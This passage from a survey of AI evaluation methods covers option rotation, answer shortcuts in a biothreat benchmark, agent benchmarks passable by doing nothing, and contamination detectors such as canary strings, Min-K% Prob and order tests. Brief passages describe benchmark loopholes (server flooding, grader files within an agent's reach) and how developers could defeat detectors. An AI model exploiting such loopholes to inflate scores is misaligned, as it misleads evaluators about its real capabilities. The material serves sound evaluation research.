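In a further test, the monkeys had to order pairs of pictures with five to nine elements, numbers that had not appeared in training. They got no reward on these trials, so they couldn't learn the answers during the test. On half of the trials, the picture with fewer elements had the larger total area. A monkey that went by area would have been right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Rosencrantz got 73% right and Macduff 75%, and area had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

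### Rotating the answers in a multiple-choice test

An evaluator can do the same with a four-option test by asking each question four times and moving every option along one place each time, so that the right answer appears once at each of A, B, C and D. *MMBench* (2023) introduced CircularEval, a strict scoring method that gives credit for a question only if the model picks the right answer every time.

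The order of the answer options can change scores considerably. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, were consistently higher when the right answer always came first. Some open-source testing software puts the right answer first by default. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) found that accuracy on a set of video questions averaged about 56% over different orders but only 34% under the CircularEval rule.

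How much the rule lowers a score depends on what the model is doing:

| What the model does | Average over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.4% |
| Knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest | 70% | 60% |
| Knows every answer but slips once in 20 attempts | 95% | 81% |
| Always picks the longest option, which is right for 46% of questions | 46% | 46% |

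In *WOVEN* (2026), one model scored 0.4% on a set of spatial questions under the strict rule, exactly what guessing would produce.

Rotating the options doesn't stop a model from using their length to guess the answer, because moving an option doesn't change its length. Rotation also only partly controls for memorization. A model that has memorized "the answer is C" from a published answer key will fail when the right option moves, but one that has memorized the text of the right option will pass.

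Length is harder to counterbalance than position because changing it means rewriting the options. The evaluator can make all four options about equally long, or make the right one the longest in a quarter of the questions, the second longest in another quarter, and so on. Always choosing the longest option then scores 25%. But if the right option is never the longest, a model can score 33% by discarding the longest and guessing among the other three. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this risk in *Deep Ignorance* when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions. They asked for options of similar length, but also asked Claude to try to avoid making the right answer the longest.

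Rewriting can introduce mistakes too. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of a popular general-knowledge test, with extra wrong options written by a language model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used AI judges to look for flaws in both versions. The judges found options marked wrong that were right in 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions, up from 10% in the original. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check any options that an evaluator has rewritten to equalize their length.

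The all-or-nothing rule can also be too strict. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) instead counts the share of rotations that a model gets right, arguing that requiring perfect consistency lowers scores unfairly, especially when there are many options. A model that slips once in 20 attempts would get all ten rotations of a ten-option question right only 60% of the time. In a dangerous-capability test, it would look much less knowledgeable than it is. Reporting both the average share and the strict score avoids this. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the average predicts the strict score, as in the table, where an average of 70% goes with a strict score of 60%. A strict score well below the prediction suggests slips or partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options but not three.

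### What a changing answer means

A model's answer may change under rotation because the model is unsure, or because it prefers certain letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separated the two in tests of 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes between rotations. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. Then:

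unevenness of all answers across the letters = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The equation holds exactly because a model that sticks with the same option picks A, B, C and D once each as that option moves, so only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 therefore has the same unevenness, 0.02, as one that changes its answer on 10% with a skew of 0.2. The first model is often unsure, while the second is seldom unsure but strongly favors some letters when it is.

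The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, which fits the idea that flips come from uncertainty. The flip rate also limits how much the choice of rotation can change the overall score, so with a flip rate of 8%, the score can change by at most 8 percentage points.

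The usual remedies address different parts of the problem. Dividing out a model's preference for each answer letter mainly reduced the skew. Asking each question in two opposite orders and combining the probabilities mainly reduced the flip rate, but part of that reduction came from answers that were consistently wrong.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites experiments by Tamba on four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above 95%, there are too few wrong answers for the bias to show up. Position may therefore hardly affect the strongest models on easy tests, but it can still matter on the hard questions needed to evaluate them.

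Simple rotation also keeps the options in the same circular order, so each one usually follows the same neighbor. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) instead uses a random Latin square, which puts every option in every position exactly once and lets the neighbors change. With four options, this uses four of the 24 possible orders. A model that is right in all four could still fail in one of the other 20, so even this strict score can be too high.

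### Answering a biothreat test without the question

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 four-option questions that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological threats without asking for anything dangerous. Developers often use it to check whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues audited it for an experiment on filtering biology text out of training data, because a model that could guess the answers would seem to know things it didn't.

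Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and requires no knowledge of biology. Given the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test.

If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions (1,273 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4). If they had achieved their actual scores but their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on about 179 (1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), still less than half of the observed 405. The models must therefore have been responding to some of the same features of the options, which could be length, another cue in the wording, or the biology.

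Memorization of the test is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's reported training cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 partly for this reason. Memorization is harder to rule out for the other two models.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. They used other models to choose which questions to remove, which is better than using the model under test. A model that guesses will get some questions right by luck, and removing those questions would leave a sample on which it had already done badly.

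### Scoring answers that the model can't see

They also made a version without visible options. The model sees only the question, followed by the word "Answer", and the evaluator calculates how probable the model considers each of the four possible answers as a continuation. For an answer of L tokens:

score = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)] / L

Each p is the probability of that token given the question and the answer so far. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

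Dividing by L matters because every extra token makes the whole answer less probable. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The short answer is four times as probable overall (0.0625 compared with 0.0156), even though each of its tokens is less probable. After dividing by L, the long answer scores higher, with an average log probability of −0.69 compared with −1.39 for the short one.

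This version has 1,076 questions. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They tested several small open-weight models on all three sets:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 868 remaining | No visible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
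| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, trained on unfiltered text | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Shortcuts may account for only part of the 26-point fall in Llama's score between the first column and the last. When the options are present, a model can also use its knowledge to rule out false ones, which is legitimate. The question sets also differ, because the no-options version leaves out 197 questions, though it must still contain at least 208 of the 405 that the three models answered from the options alone.

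The scoring method has its own biases. A long answer often ends with predictable words, which raise its average, so length can still affect the result. An answer in unusual wording may get a low score even if the model has learned the fact. The model also cannot reason before its answer is scored, which makes the method better suited to factual recall than to problem-solving. Evaluators who want to test a reasoning model without showing it the options can ask for a written answer and have an expert grade it, but that costs more.

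A model may also do badly on multiple-choice questions because it has seen few of them, even if it knows the answers. The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues might have removed practice questions along with the biology, so they gave both a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the filter's biology terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the gap. But both models had already trained on a very large collection of instructions and questions, so practice might still matter for a model that hadn't.

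### When a right answer without the question is real knowledge

The 405 questions may not all be flawed. One of them asks what a particular influenza enzyme does. Only one of the four options is a true description of the enzyme, so a virologist could probably pick it out without reading the question. It is also the longest option, so someone who knows nothing about viruses could pick it too. A correct answer doesn't show whether the test-taker recognized the true description or just chose the longest option.

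The 405 questions seem to depend on biological knowledge as well as test-taking tricks. When O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text from the training data with the stricter of two filters, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.1% on these questions and from 43.2% to 34.7% on the other 868. On both sets, the model lost about half of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. If the 405 questions measured only test-taking tricks, the filtering should hardly have affected accuracy on them.

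The 405 questions probably contain more shortcuts than the other 868. The milder filter removed only about a third of the above-chance score on the 405, compared with half on the 868. Even the strictly filtered model scored nearly twice chance on the 405, though some of that could come from biology that the filter missed.

Llama 3.1's score may also have dropped from 72.4% to 64.6% partly because the deleted questions were easier for everyone. As with altered questions, testing experts on both sets could show how much harder the remaining 868 questions are.

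*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested how 12 models answer multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks with and without the question text. Given only the options, all the models beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering helped in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

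The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. On the science set, the guessed question meant the same as the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

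This is good evidence that success without the question isn't always a flaw, but it has two weaknesses. Written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer, although these samples passed several standard checks. A model might also reconstruct a question because it has seen that question before. The guesses never matched the original word for word, but the researchers say they can't rule out leakage from public benchmarks.

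Changing the answer options can give firmer evidence than reading the model's reasoning. In one question about heat-producing reactions, the correct answer was "car engine", and the other options were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with "gas stove", also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. This is only one question, but an evaluator could do the same for a whole test by removing a suspected cue while keeping a correct answer among the options.

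*BenchMarker* flags a question as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but the rule flagged only 6%. The rule may be too lenient, because the same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. A model that has memorized a question could infer it from the options, and the rule would then not flag it.

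Removing the flagged questions didn't change the ranking of ten models across 12 benchmarks. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone testing for dangerous capabilities, where the score itself matters. Removing questions can lower two models' scores below the level that would trigger stronger protections without changing their order.

For such a test, evaluators should report the score on all the questions, the score when the model sees only the options, and the score after removing suspicious questions. They could also show only the options to subject experts and to people who are good at exams but don't know the subject. Questions that both groups answer correctly probably contain a shortcut. If only the experts do well, deleting the questions would remove evidence of real knowledge.

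### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Agent tasks rarely have options to rotate, but the evaluator can run a similar control by counting how many tasks a program with no ability passes.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks whether the database ends in the right state, which for these tasks means unchanged, so it can't distinguish an agent that checked the ticket and refused from one that did nothing.

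Pairing the tasks would fix this much as rotation does. For every customer who should not get a refund, the evaluator can add an otherwise identical customer who should, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. In a hacking test, the evaluator could likewise pair each vulnerable program with its repaired copy.

Evaluators can also damage a correct solution to check whether the grader rejects it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted one database change in a successful τ-bench run, and the score fell from 1 to 0, as it should. The study also found a problem similar to the format problem in multiple-choice tests. τ-bench comes with four versions of the software that connects the model to its tools. One version ends the task if the model makes a formatting mistake in a command, while another tolerates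 the mistake. An agent's score can therefore depend on which version the evaluator chose, so a fair comparison should use the same version for every model or test each model with several.

Running a do-nothing agent reveals only the simplest flaws. It would not reveal the server-crashing trick that CAISI found in its logs, which requires some action but little skill. A short script that floods every server with requests would show how many tasks can be passed that way.

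Finding such a loophole doesn't prove that a particular model used it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found loopholes in 24 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark, but several agents completed such tasks by doing the intended work. Those successes are still evidence of ability if the logs show how the agents achieved them. The loopholes still need closing because the next model may use them. In 19 of the 24 tasks, they came from files or other information left within the agent's reach, or from faults in the scoring process. The recommended repairs include keeping the grader's files away from the agent and generating new secret test data for every run.

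## Detecting that a model has seen a test

Even a test without shortcuts can give a misleading score if the model saw the questions in training. How evaluators can look for direct evidence of this depends on their access. Developers can search the training data. Outsiders usually can't, but if a model's weights are public, they can read the probability it gives to each token and examine its internal activity. With many commercial models, they see only the answers.

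### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan with n = 8. The developers indexed the 8-grams from the test questions, answers and accompanying passages, then searched each training document for matches. They scanned for 208 benchmarks and removed documents that matched any of the 18 whose results they report. In the most affected collection, 0.026% of documents matched.

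That percentage can be tiny even when the model has seen every test question. For example, if a billion training documents include one copy of each of a test's 500 questions, only 0.00005% of the documents match. Developers should therefore also report the share of test questions found in the training data.

Some of the matches that an n-gram scan finds between a test and training data are harmless. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reading test built from Wikipedia articles, which will overlap with any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions never appeared there. It is more worrying that the scan misses paraphrased or translated questions.

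Embeddings can catch some test questions that appear in the training data in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The evaluator compares the embedding of each test question with those of the training documents and checks the closest matches by hand or with another model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports such a search of the training data for Olmo, an open model. Most of the programming problems tested had at least one reworded duplicate, and standard cleaning methods removed few of these duplicates. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked only 100 close matches for each problem.

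A looser search also makes it harder to say what counts as contamination. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts words with similar meanings, and lists 36 test questions that only this tool flagged. One match is a passage on the difference between direct and alternating current. A model that learned the difference from that passage is retrieving a fact, as a student who read it in a textbook would. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator may want to detect exactly this kind of retrieval.

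Outsiders sometimes search the web instead of the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. But a page on the web may not have been in the training data, and short search results can miss a page that was.

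### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can remove every document containing it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the marker, it has probably trained on a file that contained it, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) explains.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a marker of 28 characters. Its creators first look for an exact copy in the model's output, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. They then look for near copies, since a model may remember the marker imperfectly:

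similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes needed) / (length of the longer string)

One wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

The creators published this marker in a public repository and attached it to every question in a private set. If a model reproduced it, they would conclude that the private questions had leaked, but only if the model's developers never had access to the repository. That lack of access is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web. Using a different marker for each set would avoid the problem.

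Canary strings depend on cooperation. A developer who wants a higher score can ignore or delete the string. People who copy a question into a blog post may leave the string out, so an honest developer's filter would miss the copy.

### Reading the token probabilities

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most such methods assume that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a widely used version called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the tokens that the model found most surprising:

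Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

The sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. With that setting, only the two least probable tokens count in a text of ten. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is about −3.5. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, and this higher score is stronger evidence that the model has seen the text.

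A test of the method used 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, which the models had presumably trained on, and 394 on events from 2023 or later, which they could not have seen. The average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Even this modest result may be too favorable, because the two groups of articles differ in age as well as exposure. Recent events involve new names and facts, which an older model would predict poorly even if it had memorized nothing. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the articles, the average AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. It should have fallen further if the detector relied on memorized wording. Detection also worked better on longer texts, and many test questions are short.

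Predictable text is another problem, as it is in extraction tests. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct for this by subtracting a measure of how uncertain the model was:

score = average of (−log p) − λ × average entropy

Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens, and λ sets the size of the correction. A lower score suggests that the model has seen the text. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.5 in two sentences. In the first, one other word has the remaining probability, and the entropy is about 0.7. In the second, a hundred other words share it equally, and the entropy is about 3.0. The second is better evidence of exposure because the model picked out the right word from many candidates.

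*Gap-K%* (2026) explains that an earlier refinement, Min-K%++, compares each token's log probability with the average and spread of the model's predictions at that point. Ke and colleagues improved average AUC by at most 3.5% over existing methods, so predictability remains a serious limitation.

### Testing the order of the questions

Oren and colleagues found a way to limit false alarms. The order of the questions in a benchmark is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should have no particular preference for the published order. A model that has memorized the file may find that order more probable than others. The evaluator calculates the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, then in many random orders:

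p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. A model that had not seen the benchmark would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time.

Much smaller p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so a second version of the test divides the benchmark into blocks, usually 50. It compares the probability of each block's published order with the average for shuffled versions of that block, then checks whether the published order is more probable on average across the blocks.

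To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, each included between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies of a benchmark.

They also ran 38 tests on existing models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, which is only borderline given the number of tests.

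The test's guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, because a model may assign higher probability to questions in a sensible sequence without having seen them. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them. A developer can also defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training, and the test won't detect exposure through paraphrases or scattered web pages. A positive result shows that the file was in the training data, but not which answers the model has memorized.

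### Asking the model to fill in the gaps

Evaluators who see only a model's output can give the model the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave two models the first 60% of each question from several mathematics tests. The table shows how often the models reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
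|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each one, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than both models, Qwen got 2.0% right and Llama 1.0%. Qwen's drop on the new questions makes it very hard to explain its MATH-500 results by mathematical skill.

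This finding also helped explain why Qwen, as other researchers had reported, improved on mathematics tests even when they rewarded its answers at random during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

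The hidden part of a question must be long enough that a model can't guess it. When Wu and colleagues hid only the last 20% of each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen completed five exactly and Llama completed three. Many competition problems end in stock phrases, so this is weak evidence of exposure. As with any extraction test, failure is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the question, and in dangerous biology the model may be refusing to answer.

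Another method hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to reconstruct it. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on their 513 questions, and separately hid one word of each question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half the words of the missing option or the exact missing word. This flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions across six models, compared with 13.8% for the web search.

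The higher figure is not a good estimate of contamination, because many of the gaps are guessable. If the visible options are Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune, "Uranus" is a natural guess for the fourth. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, but did not measure how often the models could fill gaps in new questions. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also suspicious. It never reproduced an option or word exactly, but it matched at least half the words of an option 76.6% of the time. The scoring program may have found those words somewhere in the model's long reasoning, though Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the result to a distinctive form of memorization.

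### Comparing scores with a reference test

ConStat tests for inflated scores rather than memorized text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes it as a statistical comparison between a suspect benchmark and a reference benchmark. Suppose models that score 60% on the reference benchmark usually score about 62% on the suspect one. If a new model scores 60% on the reference benchmark but 78% on the suspect one, the second score is about 16 points higher than expected and may be inflated.

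Comparing a model's score on a test with its score on a reference test can reveal leakage even if the model trained on paraphrases or translations, because the comparison doesn't depend on the wording. The reference test must measure the same ability, and the model must not have seen it. If both tests leaked, both scores may be too high and the gap between them will look normal. An unusual gap can also have a cause other than leakage, such as extra training on a topic that is more common in one test than the other.

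### Watching an answer form inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion to every layer to see when the model begins to favor an answer. The method works on problems with numerical answers. At each layer, it records the probabilities of the ten digits, the highest of these probabilities, their entropy, and how much each of these 12 values has changed since the previous layer. A small neural network then classifies the problem as seen or unseen.

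The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when they seemed to have memorized the problem. But models may also settle early on easy problems. The seen and unseen problems came from different benchmarks, so the classifier could partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. He and colleagues also describe all their "unseen" benchmarks as newer than the models, although one, Minerva Math, dates from 2022.

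A second experiment avoids most of these problems by using the same questions throughout. The classifier flagged 2.2% of them before extra training and up to 45.1% after the model had trained on them for 32 passes, which is good evidence that exposure changes the signal. But by then the model could complete 78.5% of the questions exactly, so the classifier still missed many that the model had memorized.

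The classifier flagged 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU. The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the others. The model may have memorized the flagged questions, or they may have been easier.

### How the detectors compare

He et al. compared LogitTrace with four other methods on original, rephrased and translated questions. One of the other methods checks whether a model gives nearly the same answer on repeated attempts, which can be a sign of memorization. The first three columns of figures show how many of the "seen" problems each method detected with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often each method wrongly flagged a rephrased "unseen" problem.

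| Method | Original | Rephrased | In French | False alarms, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the question | 100% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Guessing hidden text | 98.2% | 29.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Average token probability | 93.7% | 36.1% | 31.5% | 10.6% |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 60.0% | 59.8% | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| LogitTrace | 95.7% | 63.0% | 46.4% | 4.1% |

The 100% in the first row is meaningless because the researchers had labeled a problem as seen only if the model could complete it. The completion test was useless after rephrasing, when it flagged unseen problems slightly more often than seen ones. LogitTrace did best overall but still missed more than a third of the rephrased problems and more than half of the French ones.

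Researchers did no better at detecting whether a model had trained on a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signals, such as token probabilities, and compares the suspect benchmark with similar text that the model has not seen. In a first experiment, with equal numbers of seen and unseen collections, it was right 28 times out of 32. It did worse on real benchmarks. For all three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, it wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, as seen. The researchers had used the benchmarks' test questions as the unseen text, and these may have differed from the training questions in difficulty or style. In every medical model tested,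 the method also missed real exposure to the training questions of one medical exam.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write new endings for the benchmark's texts, which serve as the comparison. Benchmarks are usually too small to train that model well, so the new endings look artificial. The method was right only 12 times out of 32 in the first experiment, but 23 times when a much larger collection was available.

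The last method, CoDeC, places another item from the benchmark before each question. The added item usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar question, but it may not help if the model has already trained on the benchmark. CoDeC flagged every collection in the first experiment, so it was right exactly half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it only to compare models, and consider a developer's openness about its training data more reliable than any of the three methods.

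Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions with worked solutions, then tried ten detectors. Several worked moderately well at first. After the models underwent reinforcement learning on other problems, most detectors became less accurate, and some were soon close to guessing.

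After the reinforcement learning, the models still scored higher for having seen the test. One averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages without the test questions. Detection became harder because reinforcement learning had narrowed the difference in probability between seen and unseen questions, which many detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues traced this to clipping, a common technique that limits how much a single answer can change the model. The AUC of one simple detector fell by 14 percentage points with clipping, but by only 2 points without it.

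They also trained reasoning models on test questions as a last step. Scores rose, but almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. One reason is that the models also became more confident about similar questions they had not seen, so they may have learned something general from the test as well as particular answers. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, but leading developers also use reinforcement learning, so a clean result on a newer reasoning model is weak evidence that it has not seen the test.

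### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the problem and the code before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair.

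By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** rejected correct fixes that differed from the original in some detail. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
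- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for things the description had not asked for. In one task, the original fix had solved three problems, but the description covered only one.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

The audit covered tasks that were already proving difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task was sound, about 82 of the 500 were flawed. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

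GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and suggested that the web framework Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". The correct version was 4.1. A model that supplies an unstated detail like this has probably seen the original fix or a description of it, so an unfair test can reveal prior exposure even if it was not designed to.

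OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identification number, its description, the original fix and the tests. It could question a model for up to 15 turns and change its approach after each one. Another model judged how much the answers revealed about the task. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and people reviewed the published examples.

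All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a task's number and returned details of the description and the exact code change. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing part of the description, but that part said a function should not query the database when the username is missing, so a good programmer could have guessed much of the fix.

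Claude named the right file and function and quoted a comment word for word. But the fix deleted the code Claude quoted, so a model attempting the task can see that code anyway. This is therefore better evidence that Claude remembered the source code than that it remembered the fix.

OpenAI published examples but did not say what share of the tasks each model remembered. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had turned up some contamination there, but it was much rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

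OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit found many broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the audit followed a rise in scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated process with a final human check identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

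The later audit looked for flawed tasks, but its results are also relevant to contamination. Even by the lower count of flawed tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some flawed ones. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. OpenAI did not report how often each of these happened.

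### What exposure and a clean result leave open

Exposure to a test does not prove that the model recalled the answer. A model may have kept nothing useful from a page it read once. It may also remember the answer but be able to solve the problem without it, as a strong programmer could with many of the easier SWE-bench tasks. To find out how much exposure raised a score, researchers have to compare models trained with and without the material.

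A clean result doesn't prove that the model generalized either. Suppose one in five test questions appeared in the training data, and a detector catches 63% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, roughly as LogitTrace did on rephrased problems. A flagged question then has about an 80% chance of having been in the training data. An unflagged question still has about a 9% chance, compared with 20% before the check.

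Even a perfect detector of test exposure could not rule out approximate retrieval or shortcuts, because neither requires the model to have seen the question. A finding that a model has not seen a test also applies only to that model, since later models may train on the test.

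## Adding or removing training data on purpose

A detector can only estimate what was in a model's training data, but researchers who train a model themselves can choose that data. If they train two models the same way but include the test questions in only one model's data, any difference in score beyond chance must come from those questions. They can also remove everything about a subject from the data and see which abilities disappear.

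Biologists can similarly test whether a songbird learns its song from adults by raising some chicks within earshot of adults and others out of earshot, then comparing the songs. Observing wild birds wouldn't settle this, because every wild chick hears adults sing. Most language models are like the wild birds, since outsiders can study them only after they have trained on much of the web.

Removing a whole subject also avoids a weakness of counterfactual memorization, which can miss an answer that many documents contain.

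### Putting test questions into the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and used the design of Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models.

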